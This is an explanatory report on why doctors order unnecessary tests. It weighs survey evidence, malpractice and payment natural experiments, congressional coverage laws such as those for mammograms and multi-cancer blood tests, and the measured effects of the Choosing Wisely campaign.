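Specialists may also be attached to the tests they perform. A cardiologist spends years learning to read heart ultrasounds and remembers the patients the scans helped. One study in the review found that cardiologists ordered inappropriate heart ultrasounds more often than other specialists, and other studies found more low-value care where practices owned the equipment. The American Physical Therapy Association's *Choosing Wisely at 5* (2017) cites a commentary arguing that when medical societies first listed low-value services, they tended to choose "safe bets" that were not necessarily in wide use. Professional attachment or financial interest could explain all of this equally well.

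### How far to trust the stated reasons

Physicians are much more likely to blame money when asked about other physicians than about themselves. In the 2014 telephone survey, 5% called fee-for-service payment a major reason for unnecessary tests and procedures in their own practice, but 61% thought that changing the financial rewards for ordering would be an effective way to reduce them. Only 9% of Lyu and colleagues' respondents put physicians' financial security among the top three reasons for overuse, yet 71% thought that the prospect of profit leads physicians to do more unnecessary procedures. These answers are compatible, since money can matter without being among the top three reasons. In *Evaluation of the German living guideline*, a survey of 626 family doctors, 91.5% agreed that badly designed financial incentives cause overuse.

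Clinicians are also more likely to see overuse in their country than in their own practice or among their colleagues. Raudasoja and colleagues found that 85% of physicians considered overdiagnosis a problem in their country, but only 52% considered it a problem in their own practice. Among 1,416 respondents in *Overuse of medical care in paediatrics*, 83% saw overtreatment in their country and 58% saw it among their colleagues. People who think overuse is mostly other people's problem are unlikely to give a full account of their own reasons for ordering.

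Low response rates are another weakness. APTA reports a 5.5% response rate for Colla and Mainor's survey, while Caffrey (2017), in *Choosing Wisely Brings Lots of Energy, but No Growth in Awareness*, reports 5.3%. Raudasoja and colleagues heard from 10% of the physicians they contacted. Lyu and colleagues had a 70% response rate, but they invited only members of an online education community, and half of their respondents were still in training. Malpractice ranked first in American surveys with both high and low response rates, so non-response alone probably doesn't explain why it ranked first.

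Doctors' fear of lawsuits may still be out of proportion to the risk. Lyu and colleagues cite estimates that only 2–3% of patients harmed by negligence sue, and that the number of paid claims fell by nearly half in a decade. Colla and Mainor doubt that lawsuits drive much low-value care, because by one estimate defensive medicine (care ordered mainly to lower the risk of being sued) adds only about 3% to health spending. Neither point is decisive, because a rare lawsuit can still frighten doctors and 3% of all health spending could pay for many unnecessary tests.

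Surveys also can't easily separate doctors' fear of being sued from their fear of missing a disease, because the same missed case could both harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit. Doctors may find the fear of lawsuits easier to admit, since it puts the blame on the courts. Changes in malpractice law allow a better check, because they can lower a doctor's risk of being sued without changing the risk of missing a disease.

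## What changes in payment and law show about financial and legal pressure

When a law or a fee applies to only some doctors or patients, researchers can check what doctors say about lawsuits and money. They compare care in the two groups and attribute the difference to the rule. This works only if care would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, which researchers have to assume.

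### Patients who cannot sue

Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over their care in a military hospital. (Since 2019 they have been able to file a claim with the Department of Defense, but they still can't go to court.) Their relatives can sue over care in the same hospitals, and anyone treated in a civilian hospital can sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these rules to estimate how much care doctors provide because of the risk of a lawsuit.

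Active-duty patients tend to be younger and fitter than other patients, so they might cost less to treat in military hospitals even if immunity from lawsuits had no effect. Frakes and Gruber therefore compared the cost gap between the two groups in military hospitals with the same gap in civilian hospitals, where everyone can sue. If, for example, active-duty patients cost 10% less than the others in civilian hospitals and 15% less in military ones, 10 points of the military gap come from differences between the patients, and the other 5 are the estimated effect of immunity.

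That estimate could still be wrong if sicker patients tended to choose one kind of hospital. The researchers therefore used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which sent patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. They found that immunity lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

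Frakes and Gruber call this evidence "suggestive", and 5% may be too low for American medicine as a whole. Relatives who sue over care in a military hospital sue the government rather than the doctor, so military doctors have less to fear from any patient than civilian doctors do. Doctors who see both kinds of patient on the same ward may also treat them all the same way out of habit.

### Emergency departments after malpractice reform

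Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, made it much harder to sue over emergency care by requiring patients to prove gross negligence instead of ordinary carelessness. The Hospitalist reports that lawyers in those states called the new standard "virtual immunity" for emergency doctors.

*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) used Medicare records from 1997 to 2011 to compare emergency visits in the three states with visits in neighbouring states, before and after the reforms. The reforms had no detectable effect on the use of CT and MRI scans or on hospital admissions in any of the three states. Hospital charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6% (margin of error 0.9% to 6.2%).

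Measuring three outcomes in three states gave nine chances to find an effect. If the reforms had done nothing and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one result as strong as Georgia's. So the fall in Georgia could be luck, though it may well be real.

The two studies may disagree because the legal changes were different. Active-duty patients can't sue a military hospital at all, whereas an emergency doctor in Texas can still be sued and may not trust the new standard to hold. Doctors who trained under the old rules may also keep ordering the same scans for years, while military doctors have worked under their rules since 1950.

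The effect of legal risk probably also depends on the setting. Emergency doctors usually don't know the patient, must decide quickly and have a scanner nearby. RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice* (2014) quotes Waxman's explanation that "the path of least resistance still may favor resource-intensive care". A doctor on a hospital ward has more time to wait and see, so the risk of a lawsuit may change more decisions there.

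Georgia's 3.6% is also not far from the 5% in military hospitals, and Waxman and colleagues may have missed part of the effect because they did not count blood tests and other cheap tests, which doctors could have cut without ordering fewer scans. Both studies suggest that the law has a much smaller effect than one would expect from surveys, in which most American physicians name malpractice as a leading cause of overuse. If doctors order almost as many tests when patients can't sue, they are probably more afraid of missing a disease than of going to court.

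### Doctors who own the scanner

American law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients to businesses in which the doctors have a financial interest, but it allows them to refer patients for scans in their own practice, which is called self-referral. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012) that the number of self-referred MRI scans rose by more than 80% from 2004 to 2010, while the number of other MRI scans rose by 12%.

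That comparison is weaker than it looks because when a doctor buys a scanner, all the scans they would have ordered anyway start to count as self-referred. Self-referred scans could therefore multiply even if doctors scanned no more patients than before.

GAO's better evidence comes from doctors who began to self-refer in 2009, when they acquired a scanner or joined a practice that owned one. Their average number of MRI referrals rose 67%, from 25.1 in 2008 to 42.0 in 2010, while average referrals fell among doctors who had self-referred all along and among those who never did. *GAO*, an article in Health Data Management, reports the agency's estimate that self-referral led to 400,000 extra scans in 2010 and cost Medicare $109 million, or about $270 a scan.

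These doctors chose to start self-referring, so the increase in their scans may have had another cause. A practice may buy a scanner because it expects more patients who need scans, as when an orthopaedic group hires a spine specialist. Healio's *New GAO report claims self-referral increases costs* (2012), an article for orthopaedic surgeons, questioned GAO's comparison. But a change in patients would have to be very large and coincide closely with the start of self-referral to explain a 67% increase within two years. GAO did not determine how many of the extra scans were unnecessary.

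Doctors therefore seem to change their ordering far more when they own a scanner than when they are immune from lawsuits. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one measures scans ordered by a small group of doctors and the other measures all spending on hospital stays. Overuse also occurs without profit, as it did among the salaried doctors in the veterans' system.

### What happens when Medicare changes its fees

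A fee cut could lead doctors to do fewer tests because each one becomes less profitable, but some might do more to protect their income. To see which effect is stronger, the economists Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb studied a 1997 change in Medicare fees. Medicare merged its 210 payment regions into 89, so fees rose in some areas and fell in others for reasons unrelated to local patients.

In a 2014 article, Clemens and Gottlieb estimated that a 2% increase in fees led doctors to provide 3% more care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more strongly than urgent ones. Doctors who weren't radiologists also provided more MRI scans where fees rose, which fits GAO's finding about ownership. The estimated effects on patients' health were small but imprecise. If doctors respond to fee cuts in the same proportion, a 10% cut would reduce care by about 15%.

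Medicare's payments for imaging provided a larger test of the idea. In January 2007, Medicare stopped paying doctors' offices more for a scan than it paid hospital outpatient departments. David Lee and Frank Levy reported in 2012 that use of advanced imaging in Medicare had grown by more than 6% a year for a decade, but that growth began to slow in 2006 and was only 1% to 3% a year through 2009.

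The fee cut can't explain all of this, because growth began slowing before the cut took effect and also slowed among people with private insurance. Private insurers had begun to require approval before a scan and to charge patients more for it. Kini and colleagues had similar difficulty with heart tests. The regional study is more convincing because fees moved in different directions at the same time. It also shows the main weakness of fee cuts, which is that they make useful and useless tests equally unprofitable.

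### Attacks on those who review the evidence

Doctors and companies that earn money from a service can also put pressure on the people who judge whether it works. In 1989 Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) to study which treatments help patients. In its December 1994 guideline on acute low back pain, the agency advised against early scans for most patients and found that few needed surgery. Researchers funded by the agency had also found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back.

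Some back surgeons attacked the research, and one of them founded a lobbying group that urged Congress to close the agency. A company that made screws for spinal fusion sued unsuccessfully to stop the guideline's publication. In 1995 the House of Representatives voted to end the agency's funding. The agency survived, but Congress cut its budget by more than a fifth, and the agency stopped writing guidelines. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy".

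Richard Deyo, who had led the research on back pain, described the campaign in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997 with colleagues who, like him, were its targets. The agency was also under pressure from Republicans, who had just won control of Congress, wanted to cut spending and associated it with President Clinton's failed health plan. The surgeons may have succeeded mainly because the agency was already vulnerable. Chou and colleagues' review of the back pain trials shows that later evidence supported the guideline, at least on imaging.

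Congress reacted differently to advice on mammograms. In November 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties and said the choice should depend on each woman's circumstances. Its review of the trials found that screening cut breast cancer deaths by about 15% in this age group. But doctors would have to invite 1,904 women in their forties for screening to prevent one death, compared with 1,339 in their fifties, and many women would have false alarms.

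The Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed four months later, requires private insurers to pay in full for screening that the Task Force recommends. One clause tells insurers to disregard the breast cancer recommendation issued "in or around November 2009". The 2002 recommendation, which supported mammograms every one or two years from the age of 40, therefore still applied. When the Task Force was about to repeat its 2009 advice in 2016, Congress suspended the effect of the new recommendation too.

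In 2024 the Task Force changed its advice and recommended mammograms every two years from age 40. No new trial had settled the matter, so it relied mainly on rising rates of breast cancer among younger women and on computer models. Congress had protected a test whose benefit was small and uncertain, and the experts eventually took a similar view. The case shows that politicians will override an evidence review within months, but it is a poor example of them defending a useless test.

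### Laws that name a test

Many states require insurers to cover particular tests. Since 2009, Texas has required many health plans to pay up to $200 every five years for one of two artery scans in middle-aged and older people at raised risk of heart disease. A month after that law took effect, the Task Force found too little evidence to judge whether either scan was worth adding to the usual risk assessment.

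Such laws do change how many people have a test. In a 2016 article, Marianne Bitler and Christopher Carpenter compared states before and after they required insurers to cover mammograms, and reported that the laws increased screening by between 4.5% and 25%. The effect was larger for women who had not finished high school in states that also banned deductibles, the amount patients must pay before their insurer does. But a substantial part of the extra screening did not fit the American Cancer Society's later recommendations.

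A law that names a test can also stay in force after the evidence no longer supports the test. In 1997 Congress added a yearly blood test for prostate cancer to Medicare for men over 50, with no upper age limit. The Task Force now advises against the test for men aged 70 or over. Since 2010 the health secretary has been able to stop Medicare paying for screening that the Task Force advises against. Medicare still covers the test for these men.

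### Twelve years of laboratory fees

Congress has also protected payments for whole categories of tests. A 2014 law was supposed to bring Medicare's laboratory fees into line with what private insurers pay. According to the *Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the fee for most tests is the weighted median of private rates, meaning the middle price when every test sold counts once. CMS is supposed to update the fees about every three years.

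The first new rates took effect in 2018, with a limit on how much each fee could fall in a year. Congress then kept postponing the next round. Bureaucracy Times' *Medicare Froze Lab Cuts for Six Years* (2026) lists each year's limit, which was 10% in 2020 and zero from 2021 to 2026. A summary by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats confirms that the latest delay is in the spending law of February 2026.

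In September 2026 CMS published preliminary 2027 Medicare rates for lab tests. *Trump administration sets preliminary cuts to Medicare lab reimbursement rates* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Medicare was paying about 16% more in total than private insurers would have paid. CMS expects to save about $1 billion a year by closing the gap. That seems plausible, because removing a 16% excess from the $8.4 billion Medicare spent on these tests in 2024 would save about $1.2 billion.

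Even if Congress allows the cuts, Medicare's fees can fall by at most 15% a year from 2027 to 2029. If Medicare pays $100 for a test that costs private insurers $50, its fee would fall to $85, then $72.25, then $61.41, which is still 23% more than private insurers pay.

Laboratories say that the cuts would make it harder for patients to get tested. The American Clinical Laboratory Association also objects to the method, and its objection is fair for the first round, when most of the price data came from large independent laboratories, which can usually charge less than a hospital's own laboratory. The evidence that patients would suffer is weaker. Quest Diagnostics' *Nine in 10 Voters Express Concern* (2026) reports a survey by the company, but Quest would lose money from the cuts, and the survey measured voters' concern rather than patients' access to tests.

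Lower laboratory fees may do little to reduce useless testing. A doctor who sends blood to an outside laboratory usually earns nothing from the test, unlike a doctor who owns a scanner and profits from ordering scans. Cutting the laboratory's fee therefore saves Medicare money without giving the doctor a reason to order fewer tests.

Members of Congress also intervene over individual fees. In October 2026, a bipartisan group asked CMS not to revise its payments for examining tissue samples, according to AMP's *Surgical Pathology Services in the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026). They argued that CMS was relying on a single outside analysis and that the change might delay diagnoses. Asking for better evidence before changing a fee is reasonable, but Congress seldom applies the same standard when it adds a test.

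### Coverage of multi-cancer blood tests

The spending law that delayed the laboratory cuts also allows Medicare to cover a new kind of blood test, which looks for many cancers at once, from 1 January 2029. Medicare can't normally pay for screening unless Congress has authorised it or the Task Force has recommended it.

Summaries of the law differ on how much it guarantees. *Summary of Certain Health Care Provisions* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, says the law requires Medicare to cover the tests. *The Nancy Gardner Sewell Medicare Multi-Cancer Early Detection Screening Coverage Act*, a more detailed fact sheet from the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, ACS CAN, lists several conditions. The FDA must have cleared or approved the test, and CMS must decide, through its usual national coverage process, that the test is reasonable and necessary. CMS could therefore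 still refuse coverage. It could also approve coverage without waiting for the Task Force, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *MCED Legislation Survives into Final Budget Bill* (2026).

Medicare would pay for one test a year at the price of an existing stool test for bowel cancer, about $600. In 2029 coverage would run from age 50 to 65, and the upper limit would then rise by one year every year. Because people age at the same rate, anyone born in about 1964 or later could keep having the test for life, while people born earlier would never qualify. The rule limits the cost at first, but if a million people eventually had the test every year, it would cost $600 million a year, not counting follow-up scans or biopsies.

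The best evidence so far concerns Galleri, a test made by the American company GRAIL. In NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial in England, researchers took blood three times over two years from more than 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77. The main goal was to reduce the number of cancers found late, at stage 3 or at stage 4, when the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body.

The trial missed that goal. Late-stage cancers were 3% more common in the tested group, with a margin of error from 8% fewer to 14% more, according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). Stage 4 cancers became less common, but stage 3 cancers became more common, especially in the first round. For the 12 types of cancer that the researchers focused on, the reduction in stage 4 diagnoses grew with each round:

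| Round of testing | Stage 4 diagnoses compared with the untested group |
| --- | --- |
| First | 9% fewer |
| Second | 22% fewer |
| Third | 26% fewer |

On a hopeful reading, the test caught some cancers at stage 3 that would otherwise have reached stage 4. It may also have found some stage 3 cancers sooner than symptoms would have. If so, similar cancers should now be appearing in the untested group. The researchers are adding 12 months of data, which should help show whether they are.

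Even a real fall in stage 4 cancers might not save lives. In UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, women given a yearly blood test had about a quarter fewer stage 4 cancers than unscreened women, but after more than a decade they were no less likely to die of the disease. The NHS-Galleri researchers expect to examine cancer deaths in a few years.

Decisions about the test have moved faster:

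| Date | Decision | Randomised evidence at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Congress allows Medicare coverage from 2029 | Full results of NHS-Galleri not yet presented |
| September 2026 | FDA advisers vote in favour of the test | Main goal missed, fewer stage 4 cancers |
| January 2029 | Medicare may begin to pay | Longer follow-up, perhaps without results on deaths |

The FDA's advisers voted 10 to 0 that the test was safe, 6 to 4 that it was effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the panel wanted GRAIL to drop its claims of "early" detection, and that the FDA will not consider clinical benefit when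 it decides on approval.

This leaves CMS as the only body that must ask whether the test helps patients before Medicare pays for it. Congress was more careful than in 1997, because it set conditions and a late start instead of simply adding the test. If later trials find no benefit, CMS could withdraw coverage. But the prostate test suggests that officials may not use such a power once millions of people expect a test every year.

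### The case for these laws

Supporters of the multi-cancer law mostly argue that it improves access to tests. The Office of Rep. Mariannette Miller-Meeks' *Miller-Meeks Bill to Detect and Prevent Cancer Signed Into Law* (2026) presents it as a way for older people to get tests that could find cancer sooner. Waiting a decade for data on deaths also carries a risk when a disease is deadly and has few good screening tests. If the new test does save lives, some people will die while Medicare waits. ACS CAN is more cautious and supports access "when the benefit is clinically shown".

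Equity is another argument for coverage. Vohnoutka notes in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that Galleri is already on sale in the United States without FDA approval. Without coverage, only people who can afford the test will get it. The study of mammogram laws partly supports this argument, because the laws had the largest effect on less educated women in states where patients paid none of the bill. But equal access is valuable only if the test helps. If it doesn't, coverage gives poorer patients false alarms too, and they may find it harder than others to pay for the follow-up or take time off work for it.

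Distrust of cost-cutting is harder to answer. An insurer saves money whenever it refuses a test, and so does a government that delists one. Patients can't easily tell whether "no evidence of benefit" comes from a large trial or from a lack of trials, and a payer has little reason to explain the difference. It makes sense for patients to want a law that an insurer can't quietly change. Keeping evidence reviews separate from budgets should help, but it hasn't been enough to win trust. The Task Force does not consider cost when it makes recommendations, but critics still accused it of rationing in 2009.

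## The Choosing Wisely campaign and its measured effect

The ABIM Foundation launched Choosing Wisely in April 2012 with Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products. They asked medical societies to list tests and treatments in their own fields that doctors and patients should question. The campaign left this judgement to doctors because patients may distrust an insurer that calls a test useless. The physician and ethicist Howard Brody had proposed in 2010 that each specialty draw up a "top five" list of this kind.

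Nine societies representing 375,000 clinicians published the first 45 items, according to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely*. By 2023 more than 80 societies had taken part, and their lists contained over 700 items. The emergency physicians, for instance, advised against CT scans for low-risk patients with minor head injuries. Each society chose its items by its own procedure, and doctors who ignored them faced no penalty. Health Net Federal Services' *History of Choosing Wisely* adds that insurers should not use the items to decide what to cover.

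The ABIM Foundation ended the campaign in 2023 and turned to a new project on trust in health care. It no longer maintains the lists, so each society decides what to do with its own. The family physicians' society keeps its list as an archive that it doesn't update (AAFP, *American Family Physician and Choosing Wisely*). The pathologists' society still reviews new proposals, but no longer under the Choosing Wisely name (ASCP, 2024). PALTmed, a society for long-term care, was still issuing Choosing Wisely recommendations in 2025 (Caring for the Ages, *Authors Share Insights on Choosing Wisely 2025 Recommendations From PALTmed*, 2025). Because nobody is in charge of the whole collection, a doctor who finds an old recommendation may not be able to tell whether it is still good advice.

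Similar campaigns began in other countries, and several outlived the American one. The Dutch campaign, which began in 2014, moved from writing recommendations to putting them into practice, according to *Patient education materials to implement choosing wisely recommendations for internal medicine*. Canada's campaign made a similar change and now works with hospitals and their accrediting bodies.

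### What the societies chose to list

A society may cost its members money by listing their services. Morden and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that societies generally named other specialties' services instead. They also criticised societies for listing minor items of their own. For example, the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons listed a dietary supplement, shoe inserts and wrist splints, but none of the major operations that earn its members much of their income.

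Zadro, Farey and colleagues (2019), in *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments*, checked this criticism against 1,293 recommendations from eight countries. They called a treatment income-generating if it is a scheduled procedure, such as an operation, that earns the clinician a separate fee. For 552 recommendations against a treatment, they also recorded whether the society's own members provide it.

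| Who provides the treatment | Recommendations | Income-generating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The society's own members | 505 | 79 (16%) |
| Other clinicians | 47 | 19 (40%) |

Of the 98 recommendations about income-generating treatments, 79 applied to the society's own members, although Zadro and colleagues conclude that most were aimed at other clinicians. Their figures support the milder criticism that societies seldom named treatments that earn their members a separate fee, and seemed more willing to name such treatments when other clinicians collected the fee. That comparison rests on only 47 recommendations about other clinicians' treatments.

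The table leaves out tests, which made up 48% of all recommendations. Zadro and colleagues assumed that radiologists and pathologists carry out most tests, so a society of surgeons or family doctors loses nothing by listing them. They found that 23 societies had advised on scans for low back pain, while the eight societies that include orthopaedic surgeons had made only nine recommendations about low-value surgery.

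But it makes sense for family doctors to list scans, because they order them. A radiologist who wanted fewer back scans would have to refuse other doctors' requests. The assumption about income is also wrong for cardiologists who perform their own heart scans and for practices that own a scanner.

BenefitsPRO (2021) describes an analysis of 626 American recommendations, most of which had no effect on the income of the society that made them. The largest group concerned cheap services, and its share was growing. Services that bring in little money can still matter to patients, because they can set off a care cascade, a series of follow-up tests and treatments. The analysis found a high potential for this in the services covered by 388 of the recommendations (62%). A cheap electrocardiogram before cataract surgery, for example, can start a cascade.

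Some lists seem to have left out common practices altogether. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine, noticed that the toxicologists' list rejected homeopathy and an unorthodox urine test for heavy metals. He thought the list was self-serving because it left out the much more common misuse of ordinary laboratory tests.

Societies also hedged many of their recommendations. Zadro and colleagues found that 42% had qualified wording, such as "don't routinely". Most tests are useful for some patients, so an absolute "don't" would often have been wrong. But a doctor can decide that qualified advice doesn't apply to their own patients, and researchers can't easily measure whether anyone follows it. The hedging doesn't seem to have been meant to protect income. It was only slightly more common for members' income-generating treatments than for their other treatments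 (49% against 42%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence behind the lists also varied. In *JAMA* in 2014, Gliwa and Pearson sorted the societies' reasons for listing a service by how certain the evidence was, how the service's risks and benefits compared with those of the alternatives, and whether it cost more. They urged societies to list more services that offer a small extra benefit at a high price, which would have been a harder choice because patients lose that benefit when doctors stop providing the service.

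In an editorial that Gorski quotes, Howard and Gross point out that societies listed many services because no trial had tested them. The neurologists, for example, advised against operating to clear narrowed neck arteries in people without symptoms, because no recent trial had compared the operation with drug treatment. Many of the listed services are therefore unproven rather than reversed. Howard and Gross expect doctors to be less willing to give up these services than ones that failed a trial.

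### Whether physicians had heard of the campaign

The 2014 and 2017 telephone surveys on overuse also asked physicians whether they knew of the campaign. The share who did rose from 21% to 25%, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Are Doctors Choosing Wisely Yet?*. Once the interviewer had described the campaign, the share rose from 39% to 42%. If both surveys were simple random samples, the margin of error on the change from 21% to 25% would run from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 9, so awareness may not have grown.

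Few of the physicians contacted in 2017 responded. According to APTA, the researchers thought supporters of the campaign were probably more likely to respond, which would mean true awareness was even lower.

Awareness of the campaign was higher in some groups. *Choosing Wisely Campaign Builds Momentum* (2016) reports that in the survey of a large Massachusetts group, about 47% of primary care physicians had heard of it by January 2014. Primary care physicians were also better informed than specialists in both national surveys. This is encouraging because primary care physicians order many of the listed tests, but it also means the campaign had reached fewer of the specialists whose societies wrote most of the lists.

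Greater awareness might not have changed much. The physician Aaron Carroll argued in *I don’t want to be right about Choosing Wisely* (The Incidental Economist) that doctors who follow research already knew all of the recommendations. The Canadian interviews about preoperative tests support his argument.

### Use of listed services after publication

Insurance claims are a better guide than surveys to whether doctors changed what they ordered. In *Early Trends Among Seven Recommendations From the Choosing Wisely Campaign* (2015), Rosenberg, Agiro and colleagues followed seven listed services among members of health plans affiliated with the insurer Anthem. The plans had about 25 million members, according to Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes use of seven low-value services in Choosing Wisely campaign* (2015). Use of four services changed significantly over two to three years:

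| Service | Start | End | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans for uncomplicated headache | 14.9% | 13.4% | 10% lower |
| Heart scans in people with no history of heart disease | 10.8% | 9.7% | 10% lower |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers for people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease | 14.4% | 16.2% | 13% higher |
| Tests for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, in women under 30 | 4.8% | 6.0% | 25% higher |

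The other three services were scans for low back pain, chest X-rays before surgery and antibiotics for sinusitis. Their use barely changed, and about 84% of patients with sinusitis still received antibiotics.

It is hard to attribute the two declines or the two increases to the campaign. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for a change over the whole period, which began up to two years before the first lists came out, so a decline that was already under way would have counted too. The papillomavirus test was becoming more widely available at the time, which probably explains why its use rose. The data ended less than 18 months after the campaign began, and doctors may need longer to change their habits.

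Back pain scans are a good test of the campaign because many societies listed them. *Small Decline In Low-Value Back Imaging Associated With The 'Choosing Wisely' Campaign* (Hong, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2017) used claims from 2010 to 2014 and found that unnecessary back scans had fallen by 4% in relative terms two and a half years after the campaign began. The fall was no larger among people in consumer-directed plans, who pay more of their own bills. According to Becker's Spine Review's *Has the Choosing Wisely campaign worked for low back pain imaging?*, scans did not decline in the regions that most needed to cut them.

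Low awareness may partly explain this weak result. If only the 25% of physicians who knew of the campaign responded to it, and they ordered a typical number of scans, they would have had to cut their unnecessary scans by 16% to produce a 4% fall overall. That would be a respectable response, but no study has checked whether these physicians were the ones who cut back.

Two later studies followed back pain scans for longer. Pakpoor and colleagues examined emergency visits by privately insured people (Health Imaging, *Overutilization in the ED*). Pham and colleagues, who worked with Anthem, followed about 220,000 insured patients (Radiology Business, *Use of unnecessary imaging for lower back pain drops among commercially insured*). The last column of the table below gives the half-life of each decline, calculated as for Medicare's heart tests.

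| Study | Period | Change in scans for back pain | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | 2012–2014 | 4% relative fall | 42 years |
| Pakpoor and colleagues | 2011–2016 | From 34.4% to 31.9% of emergency visits | 46 years |
| Pham and colleagues | 2011–2019 | From 74% to under 60% of patients | Less than 27 years |

The fall that Pham and colleagues found is large enough to matter to patients. But the campaign reached the whole country at once, which left no unexposed group of American doctors for comparison, and private insurers' approval rules could also explain part of the fall. Kini and colleagues found that the trend in Medicare's heart tests did not change when the campaign began.

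Across low-value care as a whole, the share of Medicare patients who received at least one such service fell by only 2.7% from 2014 to 2018, according to the Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of “Choosing Wisely”?* About a third still received one in 2018. Some low-value screening became less common, but doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain and more antibiotics for colds.

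### Local programmes built on the lists

Some hospitals and clinics did more than read the lists. They removed listed tests from standard order forms, added warnings to their ordering software, or showed doctors how often they ordered a test. Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues reviewed 131 articles on the campaign from 2012 to June 2019 and separated these active programmes from publication of the lists alone. The ABIM Foundation's *Health Systems are using Choosing Wisely Recommendations* gives their main results:

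| What the study evaluated | Share with the intended result |
| --- | --- |
| Publication of the lists alone | 13% |
| Any active programme | 65% |
| Active programme with one component | 47% |
| Active programme with several components | 77% |

The ABIM Foundation paid for the review, but the result is unfavourable to the Foundation's own campaign, which centred on publishing lists. The tendency to publish successes is a more serious problem. Any researcher with access to insurance claims data can study what happened after a list came out, and a finding of no effect is interesting because the campaign is well known. A local programme usually goes unreported unless the people who ran it write it up, and they have little reason to do so if it failed.

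This is called publication bias, and it can make programmes look much more successful than they are. Suppose 100 hospitals try to reduce a test and 40 succeed. If 80% of the successful teams publish and 30% of the others do, there will be 32 articles about successes and 18 about failures, so readers will see a success rate of 64%. In general, the published success rate is

R = sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

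where s is the true success rate, a is the chance that a team publishes a success, and b is the chance that it publishes a failure.

By the same formula, if active programmes really succeeded only 13% of the time, teams would have to be about 12 times as likely to publish a success as a failure to produce the published rate of 65%. That much bias seems unlikely, so active programmes probably do work better than lists alone, though by less than the published rates suggest.

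Publication bias is one of several weaknesses. Only 17% of the studies had a control group. This matters because hospitals tend to start a programme when use of a test is unusually high, and use often falls back from a peak on its own. The review's success rates also count a small, brief reduction the same as a large, lasting one.

*Professionalism And Choosing Wisely* (Chernew and Wolfson, 2017) describes some of the larger local reductions. (Wolfson was the ABIM Foundation's chief operating officer.) At the University of Vermont Medical Center, staff cut a pair of kidney blood tests by 72% among hospital patients on dialysis, bone scans by 90% among older women without risk factors, and certain chest X-rays by 71% among patients on ventilators. The hospital completed seven such projects, but the paper gives figures for only these three. If the other four did less well, the typical reduction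 was much smaller.

A group of 14 health systems provides better evidence, because the Foundation chose them for a grant before anyone knew their results. All 14 tried to prescribe fewer antibiotics to adults with respiratory infections. Wolfson reports in *Celebrating 10 Years of Choosing Wisely* that all of them succeeded, 12 with reductions of more than 20%. A national decline probably doesn't explain this, because antibiotic prescribing for colds increased in Medicare. But each system worked on at least three recommendations, and Wolfson reports results only for the one they all shared.

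Canada has tried to extend active programmes nationwide. *Improving healthcare value* (Levinson and Leis, 2022) describes Using Blood Wisely, a programme to reduce unnecessary red blood cell transfusions. Seven national medical societies had already advised restraint, so the programme turned their advice into targets that hospitals could measure themselves against. The body that accredits most Canadian hospitals then gave credit to those that took part. More than 220 hospitals joined, and together they gave 75% of the country's red cell transfusions.

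It is impressive that so many hospitals joined a voluntary programme, but Levinson and Leis don't report how far transfusions fell. The programme also started during a shortage of donated blood, which gave hospitals an urgent reason to save it, and few useless tests use up anything so scarce.

### What the campaign was trying to do

Chernew and Wolfson defend the campaign by arguing that it set out to change attitudes before behaviour. In 2012, opponents of health reform were warning of rationing and "death panels". An appeal to save money would have fed those fears, so the campaign focused on quality and harm and let doctors decide what to list. Chernew and Wolfson agree that national results were mixed and that changing attitudes is hard while doctors still earn more by doing more.

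The campaign's stated goal was to start conversations between clinicians and patients, but there is little evidence that it improved them. The share of physicians who felt very comfortable telling patients why they should avoid a low-value service fell from 82% in 2014 to 74% in 2017. The campaign also gave patients questions to ask their doctors. *Randomized Trial of the Choosing Wisely Consumer Questions* found that these questions and a short video slightly increased people's intention to share in decisions about their care. The researchers did not test whether people asked the questions in a real appointment or had fewer unnecessary tests.

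The campaign did much better at getting the profession to take responsibility for overuse. Back surgeons had fought the federal advice against early back scans in the 1990s, but two decades later medical societies were volunteering the same advice. Some societies still add to their lists although nobody asks them to any more, which suggests the commitment was real. They were least willing to advise against overuse where their own members' income was at stake.

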